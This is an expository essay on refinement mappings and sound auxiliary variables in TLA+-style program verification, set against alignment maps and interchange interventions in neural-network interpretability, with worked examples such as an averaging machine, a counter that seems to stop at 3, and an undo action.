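# Soundness conditions on auxiliary variables and the vacuity of unconstrained neural alignment maps

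## Refinement mappings and alignment maps: the two notions and their vocabulary

A refinement mapping is a tool of program verification, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. It translates the states of a detailed description of a system into states of a simpler one. If the translation preserves the starting state and every step, the detailed system does only what the simpler description permits. An alignment map is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms trained neural networks run. It translates a network's activations (the numbers its units produce between input and output) into new coordinates, and researchers then test whether some of those coordinates function as the variables in a proposed algorithm.

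Each field has a theorem that a suitable map exists. Abadi and Lamport, in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988), proved that when one specification implements another but no refinement mapping shows it, adding auxiliary variables makes a mapping possible, under reasonable assumptions. This meant that the verification method was complete. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if an alignment map may be any invertible function, then one exists between practically any network and any algorithm for the same task. They concluded that the unrestricted test is uninformative. We need some vocabulary from both fields to explain why the existence of a map supports the first method but undermines the second.

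### Behaviours and state machines

Leslie Lamport started writing concurrent algorithms around 1973 and quickly learned how hard they are to get right. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2026) recalls that this led to the idea that one can define what it means for an algorithm to be correct by writing a more abstract program, then prove the algorithm correct by showing that it implements that program.

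*Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) defines a state as an assignment of values to all possible variables, including those unrelated to the system in question. A behaviour is an infinite sequence of states, which can be pictured as a possible history of the whole universe. A specification is a condition on behaviours, and a behaviour satisfies it if the system acts as it should in that history.

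Suppose a clock shows only the hour, in a variable *hr*. A history in which *hr* runs 12, 1, 2 and so on is correct. But the same universe may also contain a minute display, which changes 59 times between one change of *hr* and the next. The hour clock's specification should not rule out minute displays, so it must allow steps in which *hr* stays the same. Lamport and Merz call a step that leaves all of a specification's variables unchanged a stuttering step, and they write only specifications for which adding or removing such steps makes no difference. A system that halts needs no special treatment, because its behaviour ends in infinitely many stuttering steps.

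The usual way to write a specification is as a state machine, which consists of two formulas. *Init* is a condition on a single state and picks out the permitted starting points. *Next* is a condition on a pair of states and describes the permitted changes; in it, a plain variable stands for the value before the step and a primed variable for the value after. For the clock:

- *Init*: hr = 12
- *Next*: hr′ = 1 if hr = 12, and hr′ = hr + 1 otherwise

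A behaviour satisfies the state machine if its first state satisfies *Init* and every pair of successive states either satisfies *Next* or is a stuttering step. These conditions allow the clock to stop, so a specification that requires it to keep ticking needs another condition, usually a liveness property (a requirement that something eventually happens).

### Hiding, and what "implements" means

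Most specifications need internal variables, which nobody outside the system can see. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a queue. The natural way to specify one is to keep a list of the waiting elements, although a user sees only what goes in and out. External variables describe the system's observable state, and internal variables are used only to describe how that state changes.

A finished specification hides its internal variables with an existential quantifier. If F is a state machine with an internal variable y, then ∃y: F is true of a behaviour when one can choose a value of y for each state, after adding or removing stuttering steps if necessary, so that the result satisfies F. The chosen values need not match the values y had in the original behaviour.

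Implementation is then defined as inclusion, so S1 implements S2 if every behaviour that satisfies S1 also satisfies S2. In logical notation, S1 ⇒ S2 holds of all behaviours. This simple definition works only because of stuttering. A clock that shows hours and minutes implements the hour clock because a step that changes only the minutes is a stuttering step for the hour clock.

The definition presupposes agreement about the external variables. Suppose one specification gives a register the initial value −3 and another gives it a string of bits. Abadi and Lamport point out that nobody can say whether one implements the other without knowing how to read those bits as an integer. They settle that reading first, then treat the two specifications as having the same external states.

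### A refinement mapping for a running average

Proving S1 ⇒ S2 directly is difficult because the claim is about infinite sequences. Given a behaviour of S1, one has to find values for the internal variables of S2, and each value could depend on the entire behaviour, including future states. The proof is much easier if each value depends only on the current state of S1, because one can then reason about single states and pairs of states.

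A refinement mapping supplies values in this way. For each internal variable of the higher-level specification, it gives an expression in the variables of the lower-level one. With those expressions substituted for the internal variables, two conditions must hold:

1. Every state that satisfies the lower *Init* satisfies the higher *Init*.
2. Every step between reachable states that satisfies the lower *Next* either satisfies the higher *Next* or is a stuttering step of the higher specification.

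If the specifications include liveness conditions, a third clause covers them. Lamport describes implementation as logical implication plus substitution, and the first two conditions have exactly that form.

Lamport and Merz illustrate them with a machine that receives integers one at a time and, after each one, outputs the average of all the integers received so far. Its external variables are *in* and *out*. The variable *in* holds either an integer that has just arrived or the marker *rdy*, which means the machine is ready for input, and *out* holds the latest average. Initially, *in* is *rdy* and *out* is 0.

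Specification A keeps two internal variables, both initially 0: *num*, the number of outputs so far, and *sum*, the total of the inputs used to compute the latest output. When an integer arrives, only *in* changes. On output, A adds *in* to *sum*, adds 1 to *num*, sets *out* to the new *sum* divided by the new *num*, and resets *in* to *rdy*. Specification B has one internal variable, *seq*, which stores the sequence of inputs. B appends each integer to *seq* as soon as it arrives, and on output sets *out* to the total of *seq* divided by its length.

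To show that B implements A, one has to compute A's *num* and *sum* from B's variables:

- *num* is the length of *seq* if *in* = *rdy*; otherwise it is the length of *seq* without its last element.
- *sum* is the total of *seq* if *in* = *rdy*; otherwise it is the total of *seq* without its last element.

With the inputs 3 and −2, the mapping gives this:

| Event | *in* | *out* | *seq* in B | *num* computed | *sum* computed |
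|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | rdy | 0 | ⟨ ⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 arrives | 3 | 0 | ⟨3⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| Output | rdy | 3 | ⟨3⟩ | 1 | 3 |
| −2 arrives | −2 | 3 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 1 | 3 |
| Output | rdy | ½ | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 2 | 1 |

Without the *seq* column, the table shows a behaviour that A permits. The mapping treats the last element specially because the two specifications update their variables at different times: B lengthens *seq* when a number arrives, while A increases *num* only on output. If the mapping set *num* to the length of *seq*, the arrival of the 3 would change *num* from 0 to 1, and A has no such step.

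The general proof follows the same lines. Before an integer arrives, the computed *num* and *sum* cover all of *seq*. Afterwards they cover all but the last element of the new *seq*, which is the same as the old *seq*, so neither value changes, as A requires. On an output step the last element is included, so *num* rises by 1 and *sum* rises by that element.

A, however, requires *sum* to rise by *in*. The proof therefore needs the fact that a pending input is always the last element of *seq*. This is false of some conceivable states, since nothing in B's formula for an output step rules out a *seq* that contains the marker *rdy* where a number should be. It is true of every state that B can reach, and one proves it by induction: it holds at the start, and every step preserves it. Such a fact is called an invariant. (The invariant that Lamport and Merz print also makes *out* an integer, which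 their own output of ½ contradicts, but the proof does not need that part.)

A and B permit the same external behaviours, so A also implements B, but no refinement mapping from A to B shows this. Inputs of 3 and −2 give the same count, 2, and the same sum, 1, as inputs of 0 and 1, so the count and sum do not determine the inputs. A refinement mapping from A to B therefore requires adding a variable to A.

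### Algorithms as causal graphs

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's activation vector into a new one. Someone with the weights can compute everything the network does without knowing how it solves its task. Interpretability researchers therefore propose a simpler algorithm and ask whether the network implements it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general theory of when a network implements an algorithm.

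Their example, which recurs in this literature, is the hierarchical equality task. The input is four items, treated as two pairs: the first two and the last two. The output should be True if the items match within both pairs or within neither, and False otherwise. So AABB and ABCD get True, and ABCC gets False. Psychologists have long used versions of the task to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals.

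Sutter and colleagues represent an algorithm as a directed acyclic graph. Input nodes hold the input, and a fixed function computes every other node from its parents. The obvious algorithm for hierarchical equality has two inner nodes, *L* (whether the first two items are equal) and *R* (whether the last two are equal), and its output node checks whether *L* and *R* agree. A second algorithm computes only *L* and does everything else in the final step. A third copies the first item into an inner node and does all the computation in the final step. All three give the right output on every input, so we can't tell from inputs and outputs alone which of them a network resembles.

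Interventions can separate them. Intervening on a causal graph means forcing a variable to some value, regardless of its parents' values, and recomputing everything downstream. We can intervene on a network in the same way, by overwriting some activations in the middle of a run and computing the later layers from the new values. An interchange intervention runs the system on a base input but sets the chosen variable to the value it takes when the system runs on a source input.

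### One interchange intervention by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network small enough to do this on paper. The four items x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has four units:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Write d for h₁ + h₂ and e for h₃ + h₄. Each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it does not. The remaining layers compute y = max(0, |d − e| − 0.99(d + e)), and the output counts as True when y is 0 and as False when y is positive. (The minus sign before 0.99 matters. With a plus sign the network would be wrong whenever both pairs differ.)

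Let the base input be (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source input (0, 1, 0, 0). In the algorithm, the base has *L* true and *R* false, and the source has *L* false and *R* true, so both outputs are False. If we run the base with *R* taken from the source, both inner nodes are true, so they agree and the output becomes True. This is a good test because neither input gives True by itself, so a network that repeated its answer to one of them would fail.

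For the network, we must first choose which hidden units represent *R*. The natural guess is the pair h₃ and h₄. On the base input, the hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1), so y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the output is False. On the source input, the hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 0), and y is again 0.01. Replacing h₃ and h₄ in the base run with their source values, both 0, gives the layer (0, 0, 0, 0), so y = 0 and the output is True, as the algorithm predicted.

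We can quickly detect a wrong assignment, such as assigning *R* to h₃ alone. That unit is 0 in both runs, so overwriting it changes nothing, and the network still outputs False when the predicted output is True.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. In a small case, one can try every intervention. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, use a slightly larger hand-built network for items of three shapes. It has 81 possible inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 combinations in which *L* and *R* come from two different sources. They confirm in code that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

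The score is based on an exact condition. An abstraction map, usually written τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. In the hand-run example, it sets *R* to true when h₃ equals h₄. The algorithm abstracts the network under τ if intervening on the network and then translating always gives the same result as translating the intervention and performing it on the algorithm. In the strict version, called constructive abstraction, τ computes each variable of the algorithm from its own separate set of neurons. Sutter and colleagues also fix in advance how τ treats inputs and outputs. It maps each input to itself and maps the network's output to the answer given the highest probability.

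### From neurons to an alignment map

Trained networks seldom store each variable in its own set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs True if the hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives hidden values of about (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28).

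In an interchange that replaces the variable p, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm has p and q both true and predicts True. If we assign p to the first hidden unit, the patched layer is (0.60, 0.94), the sum is 1.54, and the network outputs False. The layer still encodes p, because rotating it back by 20 degrees gives p and q as its coordinates. Replacing the first of these coordinates turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). After rotating forward again, the layer is (0.60, 1.28), the sum is 1.88, and the network outputs True.

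An alignment map generalises that rotation. It is an invertible function φ from a layer's activations to an equal number of latent coordinates. The researcher assigns a block of these coordinates to each variable of the algorithm and leaves the rest unassigned. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the unassigned coordinates as room for activity that does not affect the network's behaviour. To perform an interchange intervention, the researcher now applies φ to the base and source activations, copies the chosen block from source to base, applies the inverse of φ to turn the edited coordinates back into activations, and lets the network finish its run. The closest counterpart of the refinement mapping is still τ, which maps the latent coordinates defined by φ to the algorithm's variables.

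Somebody has to find φ, and for a real layer nobody can do it by eye. The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues introduced a method called distributed alignment search. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes it among the "what-then-where" methods, in which one first settles on an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. It goes as follows:

1. Freeze the network, choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.
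2. Draw many base and source inputs, and run the interchange interventions on the algorithm. Its outputs become the labels.
3. Run the matching interventions on the network through φ, and adjust φ by gradient descent until the network's outputs fit the labels as well as possible.
4. Measure IIA. Sutter and colleagues do this on fresh interventions that played no part in the training.

In the original method, φ is always a rotation (strictly, an orthogonal matrix). The paper notes in passing that any invertible, differentiable function would work in principle, though it would be harder to implement efficiently.

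On hierarchical equality, the rotations raised IIA. In the first layer of a trained network with 16 units per layer, the best rotation gave an IIA of 100% for the algorithm with both *L* and *R*, 90% for the algorithm with *L* alone, and 52% for the one that copies the first item, which is about what guessing would give. The paper reports these figures on its training data. A network that computes both equalities also computes the left one, so the 90% is consistent with the 100%. Without rotation, a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60% for the algorithm with both.

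The search fixes τ only at the inputs and outputs. Good predictions after interventions count as evidence that a suitable τ exists for the inner variables. The search copies only values that some input produces, and Sutter and colleagues call such interventions "input-restricted".

### What the existence of a map shows

The two constructions are fairly similar in structure. Both maps run from the detailed system to the simple one and supply values for variables that outsiders don't see, and both fields settle beforehand how to read the variables that outsiders do see. Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that abstract interpretation, a program analysis method from the 1970s, is a special case of their theory. But a verifier writes the mapping down and proves that it works for every reachable state and every step, whereas an interpretability researcher has an optimiser find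 the map and checks it on a sample of interventions.

Philosophers encountered the underlying problem well before interpretability researchers did. Hilary Putnam suggested in the 1960s that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes the states of the system to states of the computation, with transitions to match. Later arguments, some of them Putnam's own, persuaded many philosophers that such mappings are far too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard respond with a stricter account, in which the algorithm must be a causal abstraction of the system after an invertible translation of its variables. But their definition is relative to a class of permitted translations, so whether a system satisfies it can depend on how wide that class is. Philosophers, verifiers and interpretability researchers therefore all face the question of when the existence of a map shows that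 one system carries out another.

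## What makes an added variable sound, and history variables as the simple case

No refinement mapping takes the averaging machine A to the equivalent machine B, because A's count and sum do not determine the inputs that B stores in *seq*.

Lamport and Merz solve this by adding a variable *h* to A that records the integers it receives. The variable starts as the empty sequence. A appends each integer to *h* when it arrives and leaves *h* unchanged on output. Nothing else in A changes. The refinement mapping for the enlarged specification, which they write Aʰ, simply gives *seq* the value of *h*.

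We still have to check the steps. Input steps match because Aʰ appends the number to *h* just as B appends it to *seq*. For output steps, B sets *out* to the total of *seq* divided by its length, whereas A sets it to (*sum* + *in*) / (*num* + 1). These values agree because *num* and *sum* are related to *h* just as the mapping from B to A related them to *seq*, so while an input is waiting, *sum* + *in* is the total of *h* and *num* + 1 is its length. We chose this relation when we defined the earlier mapping, but here it is an invariant of Aʰ, which we prove by induction.

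This shows that Aʰ implements B, but we wanted to know whether A does. Aʰ is a different specification, so the proof is useful only if A and Aʰ are related in the right way.

### Two conditions on an added variable

Lamport describes an auxiliary variable as one that we add to a program without altering the values that its regular variables take. In logical terms, if Sᵃ is the specification S with a variable *a* added, then hiding *a* again must give back something equivalent to S. Lamport and Merz split this requirement in two:

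- AV1: Every behaviour that satisfies Sᵃ also satisfies S.
- AV2: From every behaviour that satisfies S, we can get one that satisfies Sᵃ by adding stuttering steps and assigning new values to *a*.

Both conditions apply to the state machines with their internal variables visible, so *h* must not affect the internal variables *num* and *sum* or the variables that a user of the machine can see. Liveness conditions need no separate treatment because they are unchanged and do not contain *a*, so the result is the same whether we hide *a* before or after imposing them.

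The stuttering steps in AV2 are for cases where the higher-level specification takes more steps than the lower-level one. For example, an hour clock implements a clock with a hidden minute display, but we can prove this with a refinement mapping only if we first add 59 steps between consecutive hour changes. History variables, which record information about past states, never need these extra steps.

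AV1 usually holds automatically. Lamport and Merz break *Next* into elementary actions, which for A are the input action and the output action. They then add the new variable only by attaching one extra condition to *Init* and one to each elementary action. A step that satisfies the input action and its extra condition still satisfies the input action. Every behaviour of the augmented specification is therefore a behaviour of the original, whatever the extra conditions are.

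AV2 is the one that carries the proof. Suppose we want to show that S1 implements S2, and we have found a refinement mapping from S1ᵃ to S2. The argument then runs:

1. S1 ⇒ ∃a: S1ᵃ, by AV2.
2. S1ᵃ ⇒ S2, by the refinement mapping.
3. (∃a: S1ᵃ) ⇒ S2, because *a* does not occur in S2.
4. Therefore S1 ⇒ S2.

AV1 appears nowhere in this. If a variable violated AV1, S1ᵃ would permit some behaviours that S1 does not, and we would have to show that those obey S2 too. We might then fail to prove something true, but we could not prove something false. A violation of AV2 is far more dangerous. It means that S1 permits behaviours with no counterpart in S1ᵃ, and the refinement mapping tells us nothing about them. (AV1 does matter to someone who wants to use the augmented specification as a full replacement for the original, for example to show that the original permits a certain behaviour.)

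Abadi and Lamport had already given conditions of this kind in 1988, but for single steps instead of whole behaviours. For history variables, their counterpart of AV2 is condition H4. Suppose the original specification can step from state s to state s′, and the augmented specification has a state that combines s with some value of *h*. H4 requires a new value of *h* with which the augmented specification can take the same step. Given a matching initial state, the augmented specification can then reproduce any original behaviour one step at a time.

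### The rule for history variables

Checking H4 for every state and step would be tedious. For history variables there is a recipe that makes it unnecessary:

- Replace *Init* by *Init* ∧ (h = f), where f is an expression in the specification's own variables.
- Replace each elementary action E of *Next* by E ∧ (h′ = F), where F may contain the old and new values of the specification's variables and the old value of *h*.
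- Let *h* keep its value in stuttering steps.

In the averaging example, f is the empty sequence. For the input action, F is *h* with *in*′ appended, and for the output action it is just *h*.

A short induction proves that this guarantees AV2. Let s₁, s₂, s₃, … be any behaviour that satisfies the original specification. In s₁, we give *h* the value of f. Now suppose *h* already has a value in sᵢ. If the next step is a stuttering step, we copy that value to sᵢ₊₁. Otherwise the step satisfies some elementary action, and we give *h* the value of that action's F in sᵢ₊₁. (If the step satisfies two actions, either will do.) We can always continue because h′ = F has a solution whatever the step is. The original variables keep their values, and no extra stuttering steps are needed.

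The restrictions on F protect that last point. If F could contain the new value of *h*, someone could write h′ = h′ + 1. No number satisfies this equation, so it would block every step we attached it to.

Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, state the recipe as a theorem for TLA+, the specification language that Lamport designed, and they stress that its hypotheses are purely syntactic. To apply it, one looks at how the formulas are written and at which variables occur where. (The theorem as printed leaves the old value of *h* off the list of things F may contain, but the example just before it uses that value, and so does the informal statement of the rule.)

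In that example, a server receives integers and reports whether each one is the highest so far, the lowest so far, both or neither. One specification stores the set of all past inputs, and another stores only the minimum and the maximum. The set determines the minimum and maximum, so there is a refinement mapping from the first specification to the second without an added variable. To map the second to the first, we have to add a history variable to the second that collects the inputs.

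In both examples the higher-level specification records more than it needs to. Lamport and Merz concede that one could therefore call it badly written, but they reply that recording the past sometimes makes a specification simpler, and a specification that people will read should be simple. History variables are also useful when no mapping is involved. For example, the requirement that one kind of action come before another is a statement about whole behaviours, but with a variable that records which actions have occurred, it can be stated as an invariant. The variable exists only for the proof, so nobody has to implement it in hardware or software.

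The simplest history variable is a step counter, which starts at 0 and goes up by 1 whenever the specification's variables change. Merz (2017) uses it in *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* as the standard illustration of the rule. It is enough for one of Abadi and Lamport's introductory examples, in which the higher-level specification keeps the full value of a clock internally and displays only its lowest bits, while the lower-level one has no internal state and displays 0 and 1 in turn. Counting the changes in the display determines the clock's full value, which the display alone does not.

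### A counter that seems to stop at 3

It is easy to write a variable that looks much like a step counter and ruins the proof. Let S be a counter with a single variable x, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 at every step. It may go on for ever. Add a variable *a* like this:

- *Initᵃ*: x = 0 and a = 0
- *Nextᵃ*: x′ = x + 1 and a′ = a + 1 and a < 3

At the start x equals *a*, and every step raises both by 1, so the two are always equal. A step can happen only while *a* is below 3, so *a* never exceeds 3. Therefore x never exceeds 3.

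Every step of that argument is correct for Sᵃ. But anyone who accepted *a* as an auxiliary variable would conclude that x never exceeds 3 in S either, although S allows x to reach 4.

| x | *a* | Can S raise x? | Can Sᵃ raise x? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 | yes | no |

AV1 holds here because every behaviour of Sᵃ counts up to 3 at most and then stutters forever, and S allows the counter to halt. AV2 fails. In the behaviour where x runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, the first four values of x force *a* to be 0, 1, 2 and 3. The old value of *a* then rules out the step to 4, whatever a′ is. Extra stuttering steps do not help, since they leave *a* unchanged.

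The result is worse if we require the counter to keep counting. S then has only behaviours in which x grows without limit, and Sᵃ has none, because its counter must keep counting but cannot get past 3. A specification that no behaviour satisfies implements every specification, so we could use Sᵃ to "prove" that x stays at 0 for ever.

We can spot the mistake without thinking about behaviours, because the history-variable rule permits only conditions of the form a′ = F, and a < 3 does not have that form. If we delete a < 3, *a* is an ordinary step counter and is sound.

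The rule is stricter than necessary. If we replaced a < 3 with a ≥ 0, the rule would still forbid the condition, even though it would never block a step, since *a* is never negative. Even a variable that can block steps may be sound. Lamport and Merz describe one that predicts whether a counter like this will go on or stop, and it satisfies AV2 because predicting "go" at every step fits any behaviour of the counter. So a variable that breaks the rule may still be sound, but the verifier has to prove AV2 separately.

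### How verifiers secure soundness in practice

TLA+ users usually check their specifications with TLC, a model checker that examines the reachable states of a small, finite version of a system. TLC does not check whether an added variable is sound. Soundness is a claim about a specification with a hidden variable, and Lamport and Merz noted in 2017 that the TLA+ tools could not check specifications that use the hiding quantifier. TLC can test whether Aʰ implements B when *seq* is *h*, at least for a few integers and short runs, but it cannot test whether hiding *h* in Aʰ gives back A. If we gave it the faulty counter and switched off its deadlock check, it would correctly report that x never exceeds 3 in that specification.

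In February 2016, Ron Pressler, a TLA+ user, raised the problem on the language's mailing list. His refinement mapping relied on auxiliary variables, and he suspected that checking them would be no easier than checking his original claim. Merz (2016), in *Correctness of refinement mapping*, replied that auxiliary variables are sound if they are introduced according to syntactic patterns. He gave a rule for history variables with an initial value h₀ and an update function f, and said that its validity "is proved once and for all". The rule states only that the original specification implies the augmented one with *h* hidden, which is the direction that AV2 supplies. Pressler (2016) then asked whether the rule was valid for some h₀ and f or for all of them. The theorem published the following year covers every choice that respects the limits on which variables may occur.

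Pressler's suspicion was reasonable, because without such a rule the check can be as hard as the original problem. Abadi and Lamport encountered this difficulty with variables that predict the future. They considered replacing one of their conditions with the bare requirement that the augmented specification have the same visible behaviours as the original. This would have made a refinement mapping possible in their example, but they pointed out that proving the requirement would have meant proving exactly what the mapping was supposed to prove.

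The rule moves the hard part of the argument into a general theorem, so its soundness depends on the proof of that theorem. Lamport and Merz wrote their 2017 report as a guide for engineers and left the soundness proofs to a future paper. Their 2020 paper contains the induction given above. Merz mentioned in 2017 that work was under way to formalise the rules in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which would let a computer check these arguments.

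### Ghost code and erasure

People who verify actual programs follow a similar rule. Suppose two processes run in parallel, and each adds 1 to a shared variable x that starts at 0. At the end x is 2, but this is awkward to prove because the value of x alone does not determine which process has already acted. The usual solution is to add two variables, y and z, both starting at 0. The first process sets y to 1 in the same uninterrupted operation that increases x, and the second process does the same with z. Outside these operations, x = y + z holds. At the end y and z are both 1, so x is 2.

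A proof rule from the 1970s then lets us delete y and z and keep the conclusion about x, provided the added variables occur only in assignments to added variables. Those assignments may read any program variable, but no test and no assignment to a real variable may depend on an added one. The faulty counter breaks this rule too, since it tests *a* before it increases x.

Filliâtre, Gondelman and Paskevich (2016), in *The Spirit of Ghost Code*, trace auxiliary variables back to a 1968 report by P. Lucas at IBM's Vienna laboratory. Verifiers later extended the idea from single variables to whole pieces of program, called ghost code. Their example is a function that computes Fibonacci numbers from two running values, a and b. To say what the function does, one has to know that a is the k-th Fibonacci number and b the next one, but k appears nowhere in the program. Filliâtre and colleagues add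 k as an extra argument, another step counter, which rises by 1 with each call. They prove the function correct and then delete k before the program runs.

Deleting ghost code is called erasure, and it must meet a condition similar to AV2, that the program does the same thing after erasure as before. To guarantee this, Filliâtre and colleagues designed a small programming language whose type system marks every expression as ghost or regular. Ghost code may read regular data but may not modify it, and regular computations may not use ghost values. They proved that if a regular program finishes with some result, the erased program finishes with the same result (minus any ghost parts), and that if the regular program runs forever, so does the erased one.

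One of their less obvious requirements is that ghost code must always terminate. A ghost loop that runs for ever changes no real variable, but it keeps the program from reaching the code after it. No claim about what holds after the loop can then turn out false, so somebody could use such a loop to prove anything about the program. The counter that stops at 3 has the same fault. Both additions leave every real value alone but prevent the system from continuing, so the proof no longer covers the later part of the real behaviour.

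Verification tools differ in how they handle this. Why3, the tool that Filliâtre and colleagues work on, requires a termination argument for ghost loops and recursive functions. They report that VCC, a verifier for C programs, assumes that ghost code terminates. *Predictable Verification using Intrinsic Definitions* (2024) also requires termination, and it requires everything inside a branch or loop to be ghost code if the condition uses a ghost variable. According to AdaCore, GNATprove enforces the rules that keep ghost code from affecting the rest of the program in SPARK, a version of the Ada language for high-reliability software. SPARK programmers therefore get an automatic check, while TLA+ users have to follow the pattern themselves.

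AV2 also appears almost word for word in *Correctness Witnesses for Concurrent Programs* (2024), which concerns machine-readable evidence that a program is correct, produced by one tool and checkable by another. The evidence may include ghost variables, so it is necessary to show that adding them does not remove any of the program's possible executions. The paper proves that every interleaving of the original program (every order in which the steps of its threads can occur) has a matching interleaving in the program with ghost variables, and that the two end in the same state apart from the additions. The proof is by induction on the length of the interleaving, much like the one for history variables.

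### The target plays no part in the check

AV1 and AV2 relate S1 to S1ᵃ. The higher-level specification S2 does not appear in either of them. Merz presents the method as two separate stages: first justify the new variable by a rule, then show that the augmented specification refines the target. B did guide our choice of *h*, of course, since we were looking for something to stand in for *seq*. But the argument that *h* is sound would be the same if nobody had ever written B, and anyone who wants to compare A with a third specification can reuse Aʰ as it is. (In distributed alignment search there is no such separation, since the algorithm under test supplies the labels that the map is trained on.)

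This independence lets a verifier search freely. They can try fifty history variables, each with several mappings, and keep the first combination that works. The result is as good as if the first attempt had succeeded, because none of the fifty variables changes the behaviours of S1. We would be suspicious of an experimental result found this way.

If S1 does not implement the target, all of these attempts will fail. For example, A does not implement a specification that forbids *out* from exceeding 100, since a first input of 101 produces an output of 101. Adding a history variable to A never removes that behaviour, and no refinement mapping can hide it, because a mapping assigns values only to internal variables and leaves *out* unchanged. The proof would succeed only with an unsound addition, such as a flag that is set when a number above 100 arrives and then blocks the output step.

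## Prophecy variables and the conditions that keep them sound

History variables supply past information that the higher-level specification keeps in its state and the lower-level one discards, but they do not help when a choice occurs earlier in the higher-level specification than in the lower-level one. In a note on his paper with Abadi, Lamport recalls that his colleague Jim Saxe found a simple example of this problem and devised a more complicated kind of refinement mapping to handle it. Lamport realised that ordinary mappings would be enough if one could add a variable that predicts the future, which he called a prophecy variable.

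### An input that may not count

Lamport and Merz illustrate the problem by giving the averaging machine an undo action. Specification Ã is A with *in* also hidden, so a user sees only the averages in *out*. Specification C adds one action, Undo, to Ã. When an integer is waiting in *in*, Undo sets *in* back to *rdy* and leaves *out*, *num* and *sum* unchanged, as though the integer had never arrived.

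C and Ã allow the same visible behaviours, because an input followed by an undo never changes *out*. But suppose C has just received a 7. What value should a refinement mapping from C to Ã give Ã's *in*?

- If we choose 7, C may undo the input. Ã's *in* would then go from 7 to *rdy* without any output, and Ã has no such step.
- If we choose *rdy*, C may output an average. Then *out* would change while Ã has no integer waiting, and Ã has no such step either.

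The right choice depends on what C does next. A history variable is useless here because the past is the same in both cases.

Lamport and Merz therefore add a variable *p* with two possible values, *do* and *undo*. It predicts whether the next step that disposes of an input will be an output or an undo. The enlarged specification, Cᵖ, has these extra conditions:

- *Init*: p ∈ {do, undo}
- Input: p′ = p
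- Output: p = do and p′ ∈ {do, undo}
- Undo: p = undo and p′ ∈ {do, undo}

The refinement mapping gives Ã's *in* the value *rdy* if *p* is *undo*, and the value of C's own *in* otherwise. It leaves *num* and *sum* as they are. Here is a run in which the machine receives 3, 7 and −2 and undoes the 7:

| Event | *in* in C | *out* | *p* | *in* computed for Ã |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | rdy | 0 | do | rdy |
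| 3 arrives | 3 | 0 | do | 3 |
| Output | rdy | 3 | undo | rdy |
| 7 arrives | 7 | 3 | undo | rdy |
| Undo | rdy | 3 | do | rdy |
| −2 arrives | −2 | 3 | do | −2 |
| Output | rdy | ½ | do | rdy |

The computed column never contains the 7, so the steps that add and remove it are both stuttering steps for Ã. An input that C will keep appears in the column immediately, and the later output step is an ordinary output step of Ã. A new prediction never changes the computed value, because C makes one only when *in* becomes *rdy*, and the computed value is then *rdy* whatever *p* is.

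Real systems often undo work, so the example is less contrived than it may look. Abadi's *The Prophecy of Undo* arose from work on Naiad, a platform for large dataflow computations that rolls back some of its work after a failure. He wanted to show that Naiad with failures implements a specification in which failures never happen, and the proof needed variables that predict which choices will survive.

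### The rule for a simple prophecy variable

Suppose some of the elementary actions in *Next* are A_i, one for each i in a set P. In the undo example, P is {do, undo}, A_do is the output action and A_undo is the undo action. To add a variable that predicts for which i the next A_i step will occur, Lamport and Merz make three changes:

1. Add p ∈ P to *Init*.
2. Replace each A_i by (p = i) ∧ (p′ ∈ P) ∧ A_i.
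3. Replace every other elementary action B by (p′ = p) ∧ B.

Stuttering steps leave *p* unchanged, and AV1 holds for the same reason as with history variables. AV2 needs an argument, since *p* = *i* can block a step.

Every behaviour of the original specification is a complete infinite sequence, so we can look ahead in it to choose *p*. In each state, we set *p* to the i of the next A_i step. If no such step remains, we choose any value in P and keep it. Every condition then holds. The starting value is in P, as change 1 requires. At an A_i step, *p* equals i by construction, and the next prediction can be whatever we need because change 2 allows every value in P. Any other step leaves the next A_i step where it was, so *p* stays the same. This assignment makes every prediction come true without adding any stuttering steps.

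This argument works only if each new prediction can take every value in P. Suppose somebody adds *p* to C but writes {do} where the rule has {do, undo}. The undo step still requires *p* to be *undo*, but *p* never takes that value, so the enlarged machine can never undo an input. Every behaviour of C that contains an undo step disappears, and AV2 fails.

In this case the mistake does not lead to a false conclusion. The lost behaviours differ from the remaining ones only in hidden variables, and C does implement Ã. But the proof covers only runs without an undo. If the undo action had a bug and wrote the word "cancelled" to *out*, C would no longer implement Ã, which outputs only numbers. The restricted *p* would remove every run in which the bug appears, so the proof would still succeed. With the correct rule, the proof would fail at the undo step, where *out* changes and Ã has no matching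 step.

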